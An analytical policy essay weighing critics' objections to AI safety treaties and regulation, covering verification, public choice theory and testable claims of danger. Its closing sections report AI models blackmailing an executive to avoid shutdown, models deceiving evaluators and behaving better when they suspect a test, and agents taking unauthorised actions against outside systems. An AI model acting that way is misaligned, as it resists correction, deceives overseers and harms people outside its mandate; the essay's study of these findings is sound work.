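Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer explain in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) why they think states could not trust such a treaty. The article appeared that January in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. They regard the American lead in AI as a key part of national security, so they think any agreement that might slow American development has to bring enough benefit to justify the delay.

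They doubt that it would be, partly because they think the danger is exaggerated. They cite research suggesting that AI is unlikely to lead to new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. That claim was easier to defend in early 2025. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, describes a September 2026 Anthropic report about criminals and state-sponsored groups using its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. Barrett is not an alarmist, and he thinks technology executives use apocalyptic talk as a distraction. The report doesn't show that anyone succeeded in building a weapon, but treaty critics can no longer treat this kind of misuse as hypothetical.

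The argument about treaties themselves then runs as follows:

1. **Nobody agrees on what "aligned" means.** Proposals ask for AI that is safe, fair or aligned with human values, without settling who decides what those words mean. If people within one country can't agree on what an aligned model looks like, countries with different political systems have little chance.
2. **AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.** States that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had a clear goal, and the components were scarce, expensive or hard to move. Training a leading AI model is also very expensive today, but McBride and Thierer expect this to change rapidly.
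3. **Inspectors would need to see too much.** To check compliance, states would probably need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code. Companies had already refused early access to the first government AI safety institutes, and a rival government would be far less welcome.
4. **Rivals would cheat.** When a treaty threatens a nation's security or prosperity, the nation breaks it. Democracies would hold themselves back while authoritarian states caught up or raced ahead.

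McBride and Thierer conclude that dialogue on AI safety is wise but that the United States would be foolish to accept formally binding constraints.

Some steps in this argument are stronger than others. The complaint about alignment is fair when applied to the agreement they discuss, a convention of broad principles on AI, human rights and democracy. It doesn't apply to a limit on computing power or a joint test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. American and Chinese officials can disagree completely about free speech and still agree that an AI system shouldn't help terrorists spread smallpox.

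The comparison with nuclear materials partly weakens the case of the critics who make it. If leading models are expensive to train now and will soon be cheap, verification is easier today than it will be in five years. Critics who want to wait for better evidence of danger should worry that it might arrive just as a treaty becomes unenforceable.

Inspectors' access to AI companies is the most serious difficulty, and events since have only partly eased it. Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators such as METR shows that an AI company can open itself to outsiders when it wants to. But METR is American and wants AI companies to be safer, whereas an inspector from Beijing would have a clear interest in taking home whatever would help Chinese laboratories. An American inspector in China would have the same interest in helping American ones.

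McBride and Thierer go too far on cheating when they write that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". If they mean "never" literally, no evidence could change the conclusion, and the points about access and monitoring become irrelevant. A more reasonable and testable claim is that such states will break an agreement when they expect to gain by it and escape detection.

### Verification that keeps secrets

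The objections about monitoring, access and cheating imply a condition for accepting a treaty. All three would be much weaker if inspectors could verify that a country was keeping its promises without learning its trade or state secrets. McBride and Thierer haven't said they would accept a treaty if this were possible. They would probably still object to giving up part of the American lead, and they oppose binding constraints for reasons beyond monitoring. But most of their case against treaties in particular, as opposed to regulation in general, depends on the difficulty of verifying compliance without exposing secrets.

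To verify a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors would need to know where the large collections of AI chips are and what their owners use them for. They would also need reasonable confidence that no large site was missing from the list. Checking how chips are used without seeing the work is harder than finding large sites, whose thousands of chips need a great deal of electricity and cooling. An inspector could perhaps recompute a small sample of a training run on a sealed machine inside the host's building. The machine would report only whether the result matched the host's declaration, so the host would not have to hand over its data or model.

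Amodei has proposed that the United States and China jointly test models before release. Verifying this would require a way to find secret models, which he already worries about. A verification scheme that works for computing limits may be useless for model tests, so anyone proposing one has to specify which promise it would check.

No arms inspectorate has ever caught every violation, so if skeptics demand certainty, nobody can meet their condition. A fairer standard is that inspectors would probably discover a violation large enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond. An agreement might survive a cheat who gains two months if everyone else finds out after one, but it won't survive a cheat who can build a decisive military advantage unnoticed. The faster AI improves, the stricter inspections must be.

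### Koonin's three obstacles

Koonin was Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy and, before that, chief scientist at the oil company BP. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper from June 2026, Koonin (2026) distinguishes regulating the *use* of AI from regulating its *development*, which people often confuse. Governments can regulate use within their own countries, in hiring or medicine for example, and many already do. Regulating the development of more capable systems is much harder because laboratories all over the world are working on it. The obstacles he sees are verification, national self-interest, and the benefits that countries would have to give up.

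He ranks technologies for verification by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons are the easiest, since enrichment plants and test explosions leave traces that satellites and seismic instruments can pick up. Biological weapons are harder because a laboratory may be small, but its staff may have to order dangerous DNA sequences from a commercial supplier or vaccinate their own population before an attack. AI is the hardest. Koonin writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast, and that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account.

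Koonin's argument is persuasive for mid-sized models but much less so for frontier models. McBride and Thierer, who share his conclusion, concede that state-of-the-art training takes vast amounts of money and computing power. A government would struggle to hide a giant data centre, even if it could hide what the centre was doing. Koonin's bedroom laboratory might still cause serious damage if smaller models become powerful enough. Until then, his argument conflates the claim that nobody can detect every dangerous AI project with the more doubtful claim that nobody can detect the leading ones.

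Self-interest would remain an obstacle even if inspections were perfect. Koonin compares AI treaties with the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, which fell far short of their ambitions. Countries withdrew, quietly revised their targets or reported compliance while emissions kept rising. He blames incentives rather than insincere negotiators. The costs of cutting emissions fell immediately on particular industries and voters, while the benefits were distant and went partly to countries that had done nothing. He expects AI treaties to fare worse because a country that holds back loses military power as well as money, and the temptation to defect grows as AI becomes more important in war.

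The climate comparison suggests that verification alone wouldn't make countries comply with a treaty. Other countries could often see that a government was missing its climate target or leaving an agreement, but that didn't stop it. A treaty also needs either a penalty strong enough to deter violations or a shared interest in keeping the rules.

The comparison is weaker on shared interest. A country that emits carbon dioxide keeps the full economic gain and shares the damage with the whole world, but a country that builds an AI system it can't control may be the first victim. If Chinese and American leaders came to believe this about their own systems, restraint would serve each of them, whatever the other did. Self-interest is therefore a bigger obstacle when leaders see AI as a weapon they control than when they see it as a danger to themselves too. The July intrusion is modest evidence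 that AI can endanger its owner, since OpenAI's agents did things that OpenAI had not intended.

Koonin's last obstacle is AI's usefulness. He argues that states gave up nuclear weapons programmes without giving up cancer diagnostics, better harvests or faster drug development. Doctors, farmers and software developers would all oppose a limit on AI, and no government could hold out against them for long. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against joint testing or a waiting period, which would delay the newest models by some months and leave everyone free to use the existing ones. Koonin also thinks compulsory tests before release are unlikely to work because the risks are so broad, models have so many uses, and the technology changes so quickly.

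Koonin does support targeted international agreements where compliance is easier to verify and the case for restraint is strong enough to last through changes of government. His candidates are lethal weapons that no person really controls, the use of AI to design biological or chemical agents, and AI-assisted attacks that disrupt the command of nuclear forces, because these carry severe harms and have few legitimate uses. His model is the screening of DNA orders, in which suppliers check each request against a database of dangerous sequences.

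Koonin himself raises a problem with this model. AI can help people design new sequences that the databases may not recognise, so the technology is weakening the checkpoint he wants to use. Even the narrow agreements he favours may therefore get harder to verify the longer states wait.

Koonin also writes that progress in interpretability research would change the "underlying verification landscape", improving the prospects for wider oversight. This research tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it will behave in new situations. He wants governments to fund it as a priority, but he doesn't promise to support a broad treaty if it succeeds. Even then, inspectors could interpret only the models they were allowed to see.

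In another Hoover paper from the same month, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. As Koonin summarises the argument, Ferguson thinks the AI races between companies and between superpowers are dangerous enough to justify a rapid move to a US-China détente built on AI arms control. Ferguson sees little sign of such an agreement and describes both races as barely controlled. Both men consider the danger serious, but Koonin asks whether a treaty would hold, while Ferguson's case depends more on what may happen without one. More evidence of danger might therefore strengthen Ferguson's argument considerably without changing Koonin's view much.

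### How treaty designers answer

Some treaty supporters accept that the parties won't trust each other and design their proposals accordingly. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, proposed an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Chips are the one physical part of AI development, so the proposal addresses Koonin's complaint that inspectors would have nothing to inspect.

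The plan is less convincing on research. Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation, so a fixed limit on computation becomes less effective over time. Scher's group would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines the inspections. To enforce that, governments would have to monitor people and ideas as well as chips, which raises Thierer's objection to surveillance again. The group thinks the plan could have worked technically if states had adopted it at once, but concedes that new methods might undermine it and that the political will doesn't exist yet.

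Mauricio Baker's 2023 report on the lessons of nuclear verification is closer to the middle. Thierer cites it in the R Street study when discussing nuclear treaties as possible models, although Baker is much more hopeful than Thierer. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation includes developing ways to inspect hardware while protecting private information, and setting up a partial inspection system that governments could quickly complete once they wanted a treaty.

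This advice suits the skeptics' condition. Nobody can tell whether verification without exposure is possible until engineers have built the tools and tried to cheat them. Building them commits no country to a limit, costs little compared with a frontier data centre, and could prove the critics right. A skeptic whose main objection is verification has good reason to support the work. One who opposes even the research probably has other objections, and stating them would help the debate.

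If governments start on verification tools only after a disaster has persuaded everyone that a treaty is needed, they will have willing signatories but no reliable agreement for them to sign. No one can schedule when evidence of harm will appear, but people can work on verification now.

### Thierer after the summer of 2026

Thierer uses the word "realpolitik", meaning policy that puts power and national interest before ideals, to describe the limits of global control. The word appears in the title of the 2023 study's introduction, and he has not softened his position since. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which he published with the R Street Institute in June 2026, presents the demand for central control of AI as the latest example of a demand that every major technological revolution eventually produces.

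The Hugging Face intrusion followed in July, and then Amodei called for pacing. In late September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman responded within about a week in the R Street Institute commentary *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They describe the bill as a plan for comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation, with some of the most radical interventions in the history of American legislation.

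The commentary doesn't reveal what Thierer would think of a narrower agreement with China, because a domestic ban is very different from a treaty on joint testing. It does show that he still did not support a ban after two months of news about rogue agents. That position is consistent with the standard he set in 2016, because the July intrusion did not meet several of its criteria.

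## Cato and Reason writers: a government able to regulate fairly

Thierer's main doubt about treaties is whether other countries would keep them. Writers at the Cato Institute and *Reason* worry at least as much about their own government. Their worry matters for international rules because the US government would have to enforce any joint testing or computing limit against American companies. If it used that power badly, a treaty could be a bad deal even if China fully complied.

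Several of these writers responded in September 2026 to Amodei's essay and the alarm around it. They wrote much more about what governments get wrong than about when they would accept regulation, so most of their conditions are implied.

### Why libertarians distrust regulators

The distrust draws on public choice, a branch of economics that assumes politicians and officials pursue their own interests, as business people do. A regulator may want a bigger budget, or a well-paid job in the industry later. A company can profit as much from a rule that hurts its competitors as from a better product.

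Suppose a licensing rule costs 100 million AI users $3 a year each. It is worth $50 million a year to each of three large developers, because smaller rivals can't afford the licence. The users lose $300 million and the developers gain $150 million, so on these figures the rule is a bad one. But hardly any user will write to Congress over $3, while each developer can hire a team of lobbyists, so regulatory capture can happen without anyone taking a bribe.

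The public also tends to blame officials more for what they allow than for what they prevent. Officials who approve a dangerous product may lose their jobs, but they rarely hear from the people who would have benefited from a product they blocked. The Cato Institute (2025) counts products and innovations that never appear among the long-run harms of AI regulation. Nuclear power is a favourite example. Winter and Bullock, describing the libertarian view, write that regulatory barriers kept nuclear plants from being cost-effective and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

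Public choice theorists therefore want people to compare the flawed market with the flawed regulator they would actually get, instead of an ideal one. This is fair, but the market needs the same scrutiny. An AI company's owners keep much of the profit from an early release, while outsiders may bear most of the damage if it goes wrong. There are also unseen harms on both sides, since nobody sees the disaster that a regulator prevents.

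### Existing law and better tests first

Huddleston (2026) argues in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that people have already found better ways to balance the risks of AI without shutting down innovation. This implies that justifying international rules would require evidence that those ways have failed. Chisholm offers similar advice in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, from the Foundation for Economic Education, a libertarian think tank. *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that most supposedly new AI harms are old legal problems involving new technology. For example, civil rights law already applies if an algorithm discriminates against job applicants. Courts provide a remedy after the harm, and companies remain free to experiment until then.

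This approach suits the Hugging Face intrusion quite well, because the victim knows who ran the agents, much of the damage is measurable, and OpenAI could afford to pay. It does not suit mass death, because no company could compensate the victims. A lawsuit also can't cost a company more than everything it owns, so the threat of one deters the worst risks too weakly.

Existing law is also mostly national. An American court has little power over a laboratory in China, and nothing like ordinary negligence law lets one country's citizens recover damages from another country's AI developers. Someone can therefore prefer existing law at home and still have no answer to the problem a treaty is meant to solve.

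In August, Senator Sanders asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause AI development, citing incidents during tests of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models. Cato analyst Juan Londoño replied that month in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026). He argued that in the Anthropic and Meta cases, the testers had accidentally given models internet access in exercises designed without it, and the models then treated real systems as part of the exercise. Londoño accepts that the Hugging Face intrusion is a stronger case of lost control and says people should take the danger seriously, but he recommends better test environments as the remedy.

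He adds that a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders, who need the best models to find weaknesses first. This objection is strongest against a pause by one country, but it would still have some force under a worldwide limit, because attackers with slightly weaker models could catch up while the leading models were not improving.

Sanders had also cited a Stanford team that used AI to help make new viruses. Londoño points out that these viruses attack bacteria and could help treat drug-resistant infections. That is a good reason not to ban the research, but it doesn't show that the underlying ability is safe, since someone might apply similar methods to viruses that infect people.

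Londoño's argument about test environments implies the most useful condition in this group. If laboratories rebuild their test environments to reflect the July lessons and agents still break out, careless testing will be a much less plausible explanation. Outsiders could observe such an escape, and it could happen well before serious damage. The visits to government websites that OpenAI disclosed in September don't show whether this condition has been met, because OpenAI found them by reviewing past activity.

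Schlott (2026), in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, describes herself as "pretty libertarian" and is suspicious when everyone suddenly becomes passionate about an issue. That suspicion is a sensible reason to read a bill slowly, but it is not a condition that evidence could meet.

### Neutral, competent and open to newcomers

In *AI Executives Want International Regulation*, published by Reason, Tosin Akintola calls Amodei's hope of coordinating with authoritarian governments naive and questions whether Amodei's embedded evaluators could be neutral. Akintola notes that the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison are federal employees who work under the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Akintola finds it hard to imagine a neutral, independent agency given partisan politics and the growing reach of the executive branch.

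Karpf had nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei's evaluators would lack independence because they would not work for the government. Accepting both objections in full would rule out every possible evaluator. A more workable condition would be protections that people can check, such as fixed terms, a right to publish findings, and appeals to a court. Akintola doesn't propose these and might not think them enough.

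Acquiring the expertise to regulate AI makes it harder for a government to be neutral. In a November report on preparedness, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up (CNAS, 2025). A government can hire people from the AI labs, but Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust either the industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it.

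Steven Greenhut doubts that the government could become competent at all. In *Is AI Going To Wipe Out Humanity?*, also in Reason, he argues that officials who struggle to modernise the Department of Motor Vehicles' computers can't control systems that mystify even their creators. He accepts that AI misbehaves, citing a British count of 1,664 loss-of-control incidents in 2026 and describing a chatbot that flattered him, then refused to accept a correction about a book he had written. More incidents alone would therefore probably not persuade him, since his argument implies that the government must first be capable of regulating AI competently.

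The comparison with motor vehicle offices is partly fair. But if the creators don't understand their own models, there is also reason to doubt their assurances. An inspector can test whether a model will help design a pathogen without understanding every calculation inside it.

Greenhut also expects that the chatbot and child-safety laws favoured by California and others would protect big companies from start-ups. *Reason*'s editors raised the same possibility about a frontier slowdown in the podcast episode *Is AI Really an Existential Threat?*, and Marc Andreessen makes a similar argument. Matthew Petti makes the strongest version in his *Reason* article *The "AI Safety" Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, which argues that would-be regulators, including industry leaders, are pushing to leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. He says a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive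 the public of knowledge about AI and of the technology needed to defend against its misuse.

Petti blames a shared set of beliefs about superintelligence. His main example is *AI 2027*, which describes two imagined futures and was written by several people in the AI safety community. In the happier one, the US government merges the AI laboratories under presidential control and pressures China into placing all advanced computers under international control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. Petti reasonably finds this frightening, but it is a scenario, and joint testing of new models would not require any of it.

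Petti's objection implies that an acceptable rule would leave research open and give no advantage to the largest firms. Huddleston (2026), in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, is also concerned about competition and warns that policies blocking open-source models would harm the American industry's position in the world. A treaty could partly address both concerns by covering only the largest training runs and publishing test results. Smaller developers would avoid the paperwork until they reached the threshold, but some of Petti's objection would remain because they would then face a barrier that today's leaders never had to cross.

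### Two bills and a narrower alternative

Akintola cites two bills in Congress as proof that executives who ask for regulation will get more than they wanted. The AI Kill Switch Act, he writes, would let the secretary of homeland security slow or shut down AI systems that the government deems powerful. The other is the Sanders–Casar bill, which Cappelletti (2026) describes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

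A draft bill from Anthropic is a useful comparison. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's account of it.

| Proposal | What the government could do | What would trigger the power |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Slow or shut down a system | The government deems the system powerful |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced development, then require approval for deployment; some violations carry up to 20 years in prison | For the permanent ban, a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
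| Anthropic's draft | Block a model's release or use | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

The libertarian objection to the Kill Switch Act is serious if Akintola's summary is right. "Powerful" describes every leading model, so the trigger would rule out very little. A cabinet secretary serves at the president's pleasure and could threaten a company for reasons unrelated to safety. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) makes the related argument that the power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

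The problem with the Sanders–Casar bill is that its definition doesn't specify which humans or which tasks count when measuring "human cognitive ability." A calculator already exceeds human ability at arithmetic, and a developer who could face prison would need to know what the bill covers. The capacity to destroy humanity better describes what the sponsors fear, but nobody can safely test for it directly. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, so it is better evidence of what some lawmakers want than of what American companies will soon face.

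Any binding limit needs someone with the authority to stop a model. Anthropic's draft bill shows that a law can restrict this authority to stated harms, which would answer part of Londoño's complaint. Its weakness is that a leading AI company wrote it. Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, calls the bill "a bad joke", and public choice theory gives libertarians their own reason to be suspicious. The bill's use of the word "imminent" also raises the same timing problem as Thierer's test.

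Cato's analysts don't reject every new law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) sees room for light federal rules on core concerns after the midterm elections, since the president would probably veto anything heavier. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026) analyses a proposed self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. Frazier says new governance should address clear market failures, or cases where uncertainty about the rules holds back important development, which comes close to a stated condition. But Frazier ties those market failures to AI adoption and research, so it isn't clear that a danger to bystanders would qualify.

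### "They could just slow down themselves"

Akintola's headline ends with *They Could Just Slow Down Themselves*. A former Microsoft executive had the same response when AI company staff asked in July for a way to pace development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the executive as saying, "It is their company. They could just stop."

The usual reply is that a firm which slows alone loses ground to its rivals. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off. Let two laboratories rank the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

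| | Laboratory B slows | Laboratory B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Laboratory A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A scores one point more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. An enforceable agreement solves this by penalizing racing.

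Libertarians have several answers. Akintola argues that regulation may be worse than the problem it is meant to solve, because lawmakers won't stop at the narrow rule the executives have in mind. Another answer is that real companies are less trapped than the table suggests, because they deal with each other year after year and one that breaks a promise can expect the others to respond. Londoño sees the voluntary commitment between the White House and AI companies as a path towards self-regulation. Wheeler disagrees in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, and the July letter's signatories conceded that no company or country would slow down unilaterally.

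Private coordination could also break antitrust law if competitors agree to restrict output. A libertarian could propose removing this legal obstacle without creating a new regulator. But in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A public-choice economist should at least consider whether they are right, because a safety agreement among the leading firms could also serve as a cartel.

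Another condition is sincerity. People who say their product may kill everyone should be willing to lose some money over it, and a company that slows down first gives outsiders a reason to believe the warning. OpenAI and Anthropic have met this condition in small part. Axios reports that both said they had halted work over safety concerns, then resumed after adding safeguards. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Akintola doesn't say how long a voluntary slowdown would have to last before a request for government help became credible, so critics can always call the latest one too short.

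These answers do little about China. American customers and journalists can punish an American company for breaking its word, but they have little influence over a Chinese laboratory. If the dilemma between the two countries is real, only an arrangement that includes both can change it. The race would then be a market failure on a broad reading of Frazier's condition, but an American regulator couldn't correct it alone.

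### Judging competence in advance

A government can't show that it regulates AI well until it has regulated AI. Taken literally, the demand for proven competence would block every new regulator, including a good one. Critics who mean it as a real condition need to accept some substitute for that proof.

A pilot scheme is one way a government could show that it can regulate fairly. The Federation of American Scientists describes a June 2026 executive order as the first federal review framework for frontier models, under which companies may voluntarily submit unreleased models for assessment. These reviews could produce useful evidence if officials recorded how long each one took, what dangers they found that the company had missed, whether any secrets leaked and whether small developers waited longer than large ones. An article in Lawfare criticises many state AI laws for gathering too little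 data on whether they work and for having no expiry date. If a pilot gathered that data and had an expiry date, the government would have to justify continuing it.

A voluntary scheme shows only how officials treat companies that cooperate, but libertarians worry most about how officials behave when a company refuses.

The records of other regulators offer evidence about compulsory regulation. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) points out that aviation regulators don't need to build aircraft and financial regulators don't need to run banks. Flying is now extremely safe, which is strong evidence in regulators' favor. But the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the safety work on Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing itself before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and bank supervisors failed to prevent the 2008 crisis. *Stop the AI Panic* also praises nuclear governance,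 which libertarians cite as a disaster, so the two sides won't agree on what that record proves.

The 737 MAX case also suggests that an international arrangement could reduce regulatory capture. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did. China had commercial reasons to be less protective of Boeing, and in this case that helped. Under joint testing, Chinese evaluators would have no wish to protect OpenAI, nor would American evaluators wish to protect a Chinese company. Public-choice theorists should find this mutual suspicion more dependable than good intentions. Each side might still exaggerate the other's faults, so both would need to agree on test methods in advance.

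The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September could also serve as a trial. Outsiders could judge them by whether they publish findings that embarrass the company, whether the company removes anything important from their reports and whether it ends the arrangement after an unfavourable report. The trial would be most useful if the evaluators wanted to delay a profitable release and the company disagreed, because a favourable report on a well-behaved model would reveal little.

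Such a trial would show whether outsiders can work inside a laboratory and remain independent. Akintola doubts that a federal agency could do the same, and the trial wouldn't show that it could, because METR's staff don't answer to a president. Congress could test that separately by giving a small agency the right to inspect but no power to block a release, and adding that power only if the agency's early reports proved accurate and fair. This might take longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's forecast.

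## Marc Andreessen: a testable claim of danger

Marc Andreessen doubts that there is a danger for governments to address, whereas the writers at Cato and *Reason* mostly doubt that a government could use power over AI well. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He thinks it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

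Andreessen calls the position that AI could cause a catastrophe "non-scientific" and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone could tell "when we are getting into a danger zone". He complains that the usual answer is only that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen.

These questions only imply a condition, but Andreessen comes no closer to stating one in either of his 2023 texts on AI. He doesn't say that a good answer would change his mind, and he names no rule, domestic or international, that it would justify. His demand is easier to meet than Tyler Cowen's demand for a published model of the danger, because researchers can test a hypothesis without a full theory behind it.

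### Turning a fear into a hypothesis

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be false. "One day an AI system will destroy us" fails this test, because no matter how many years pass safely, a believer can say that the day hasn't come yet. Andreessen is right that such a claim is a poor basis for law.

His own view, that people will always control AI, has the opposite defect. It is scientific in Popper's sense because a single counterexample would refute it, but that counterexample might be the catastrophe.

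A useful hypothesis has to be narrower than either of these and name a type of model, a situation, a behaviour and a rate. For example, someone might predict that an agent that learns it will be replaced will threaten a person, without being told to, in at least 5 per cent of trials. If that were true, the chance of seeing no threats in 100 independent trials would be at most about 0.6 per cent, so that result would be strong evidence against the prediction.

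The fear that AI will cause serious damage combines several claims, and researchers can test some of them far more safely than others.

| Part of the danger claim | A safe test | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take actions that nobody authorised | Put an agent in a sealed copy of a company's network and record which rules it breaks | How it behaves in situations that nobody thought to copy |
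| Models deceive their evaluators | Compare what a model reports with a log of what it did | Whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Models help attackers | Give two similar groups the same task, one with the model and one without | Whether real attackers could manage the remaining practical steps |
| AI systems escape human control for good | Rehearse parts of the problem, such as shutting down an agent that resists | Whether people would regain control in the real world |

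Nobody can fully test the last claim without risking the event. The best substitute is to test the earlier steps and judge how easily they would combine.

Even safe tests can miss rare failures. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. A model that passes a thousand trials could therefore still fail up to 0.3 per cent of the time, or 3,000 times a day if customers gave it a million similar tasks daily. Most of those failures might be trivial, but a thousand clean trials are far too few for a model with dangerous skills.

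### What experiments have found

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 leading models from several developers. The researchers gave each model control of email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair, but nobody told it to use the affair.

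Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, blackmail almost disappeared. That comparison makes this a real test, because it could have shown the hypothesis to be wrong.

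One objection is that the researchers wrote a scenario that led naturally to blackmail. They had left the model few other ways to protect itself, and they knew of no such case in ordinary use. To check whether the models were just playing along, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. A model's statement about its beliefs is weak evidence, but this result suggests that the model was not just playing along. It also suggests that tests may make models look safer than they are.

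A second experiment offers skeptics more support. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train deception out of two OpenAI models. They counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. They trained the models to follow written principles against deception, then tested them on 26 evaluations unlike the training exercises. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

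On its face this is a thirtyfold improvement, and anyone who expects safety training to keep up with AI can fairly cite it. However, the models often reasoned about whether they were being tested. The researchers showed that this awareness made the models behave better, and they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Andreessen denies that AI models want anything, and neither experiment shows that they do. The experiments don't need to show this, because a program can beat people without wanting to win, as chess programs do.

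I would not want to lean too hard on models that are now more than a year old.

The exact rates are of little use for predicting how later models will behave. The test designs matter more because anyone can repeat them on a new model. Together, these designs meet Andreessen's demand for hypotheses that could turn out false. His question about the danger zone remains open because developers, governments and skeptics have never agreed on what rate of deception should stop a release, or how that rate should depend on the model's skills.

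Without an agreed threshold, people disagree even about real events. The July intrusion at Hugging Face was unauthorised and happened outside any laboratory simulation, yet in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) maintains that the agents were neither "cheating" nor "hacking". He says OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly and they followed a logical path to an outside server. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepts that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" but objects to a popular retelling about secret AI civilisations. Researchers cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* called the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

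These critics dispute what the conduct means more than whether it happened. A developer could prevent much of this argument by publishing, before it tests a model, which results would make it stop. Skeptics could do the same by naming the result that would worry them, but Andreessen has not named one.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen is also suspicious of the people who ask for rules. He borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in 1983 that restrictions on alcohol sales benefited both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who made money selling alcohol illegally.

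In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and his example is banking reform. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. By 2023, Andreessen says, those banks were much larger.

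Andreessen concedes that identifying people's motives isn't enough and that the Baptists may be right. His argument therefore gives no reason to think AI is safe. It is better understood as a prediction that safety rules will mainly protect the leading companies, and several kinds of evidence could count against it.

One is a rule that would hurt its sponsors more than their rivals. Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one is a mixed case. It would delay whichever company had just built the most capable model, which is often Anthropic. But a general slowdown also helps the leader stay ahead, and Karpf describes Anthropic as winning the race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a claimed potential market of $30 trillion. A rule that covered only the largest developers would be harder to explain as protection from start-ups.

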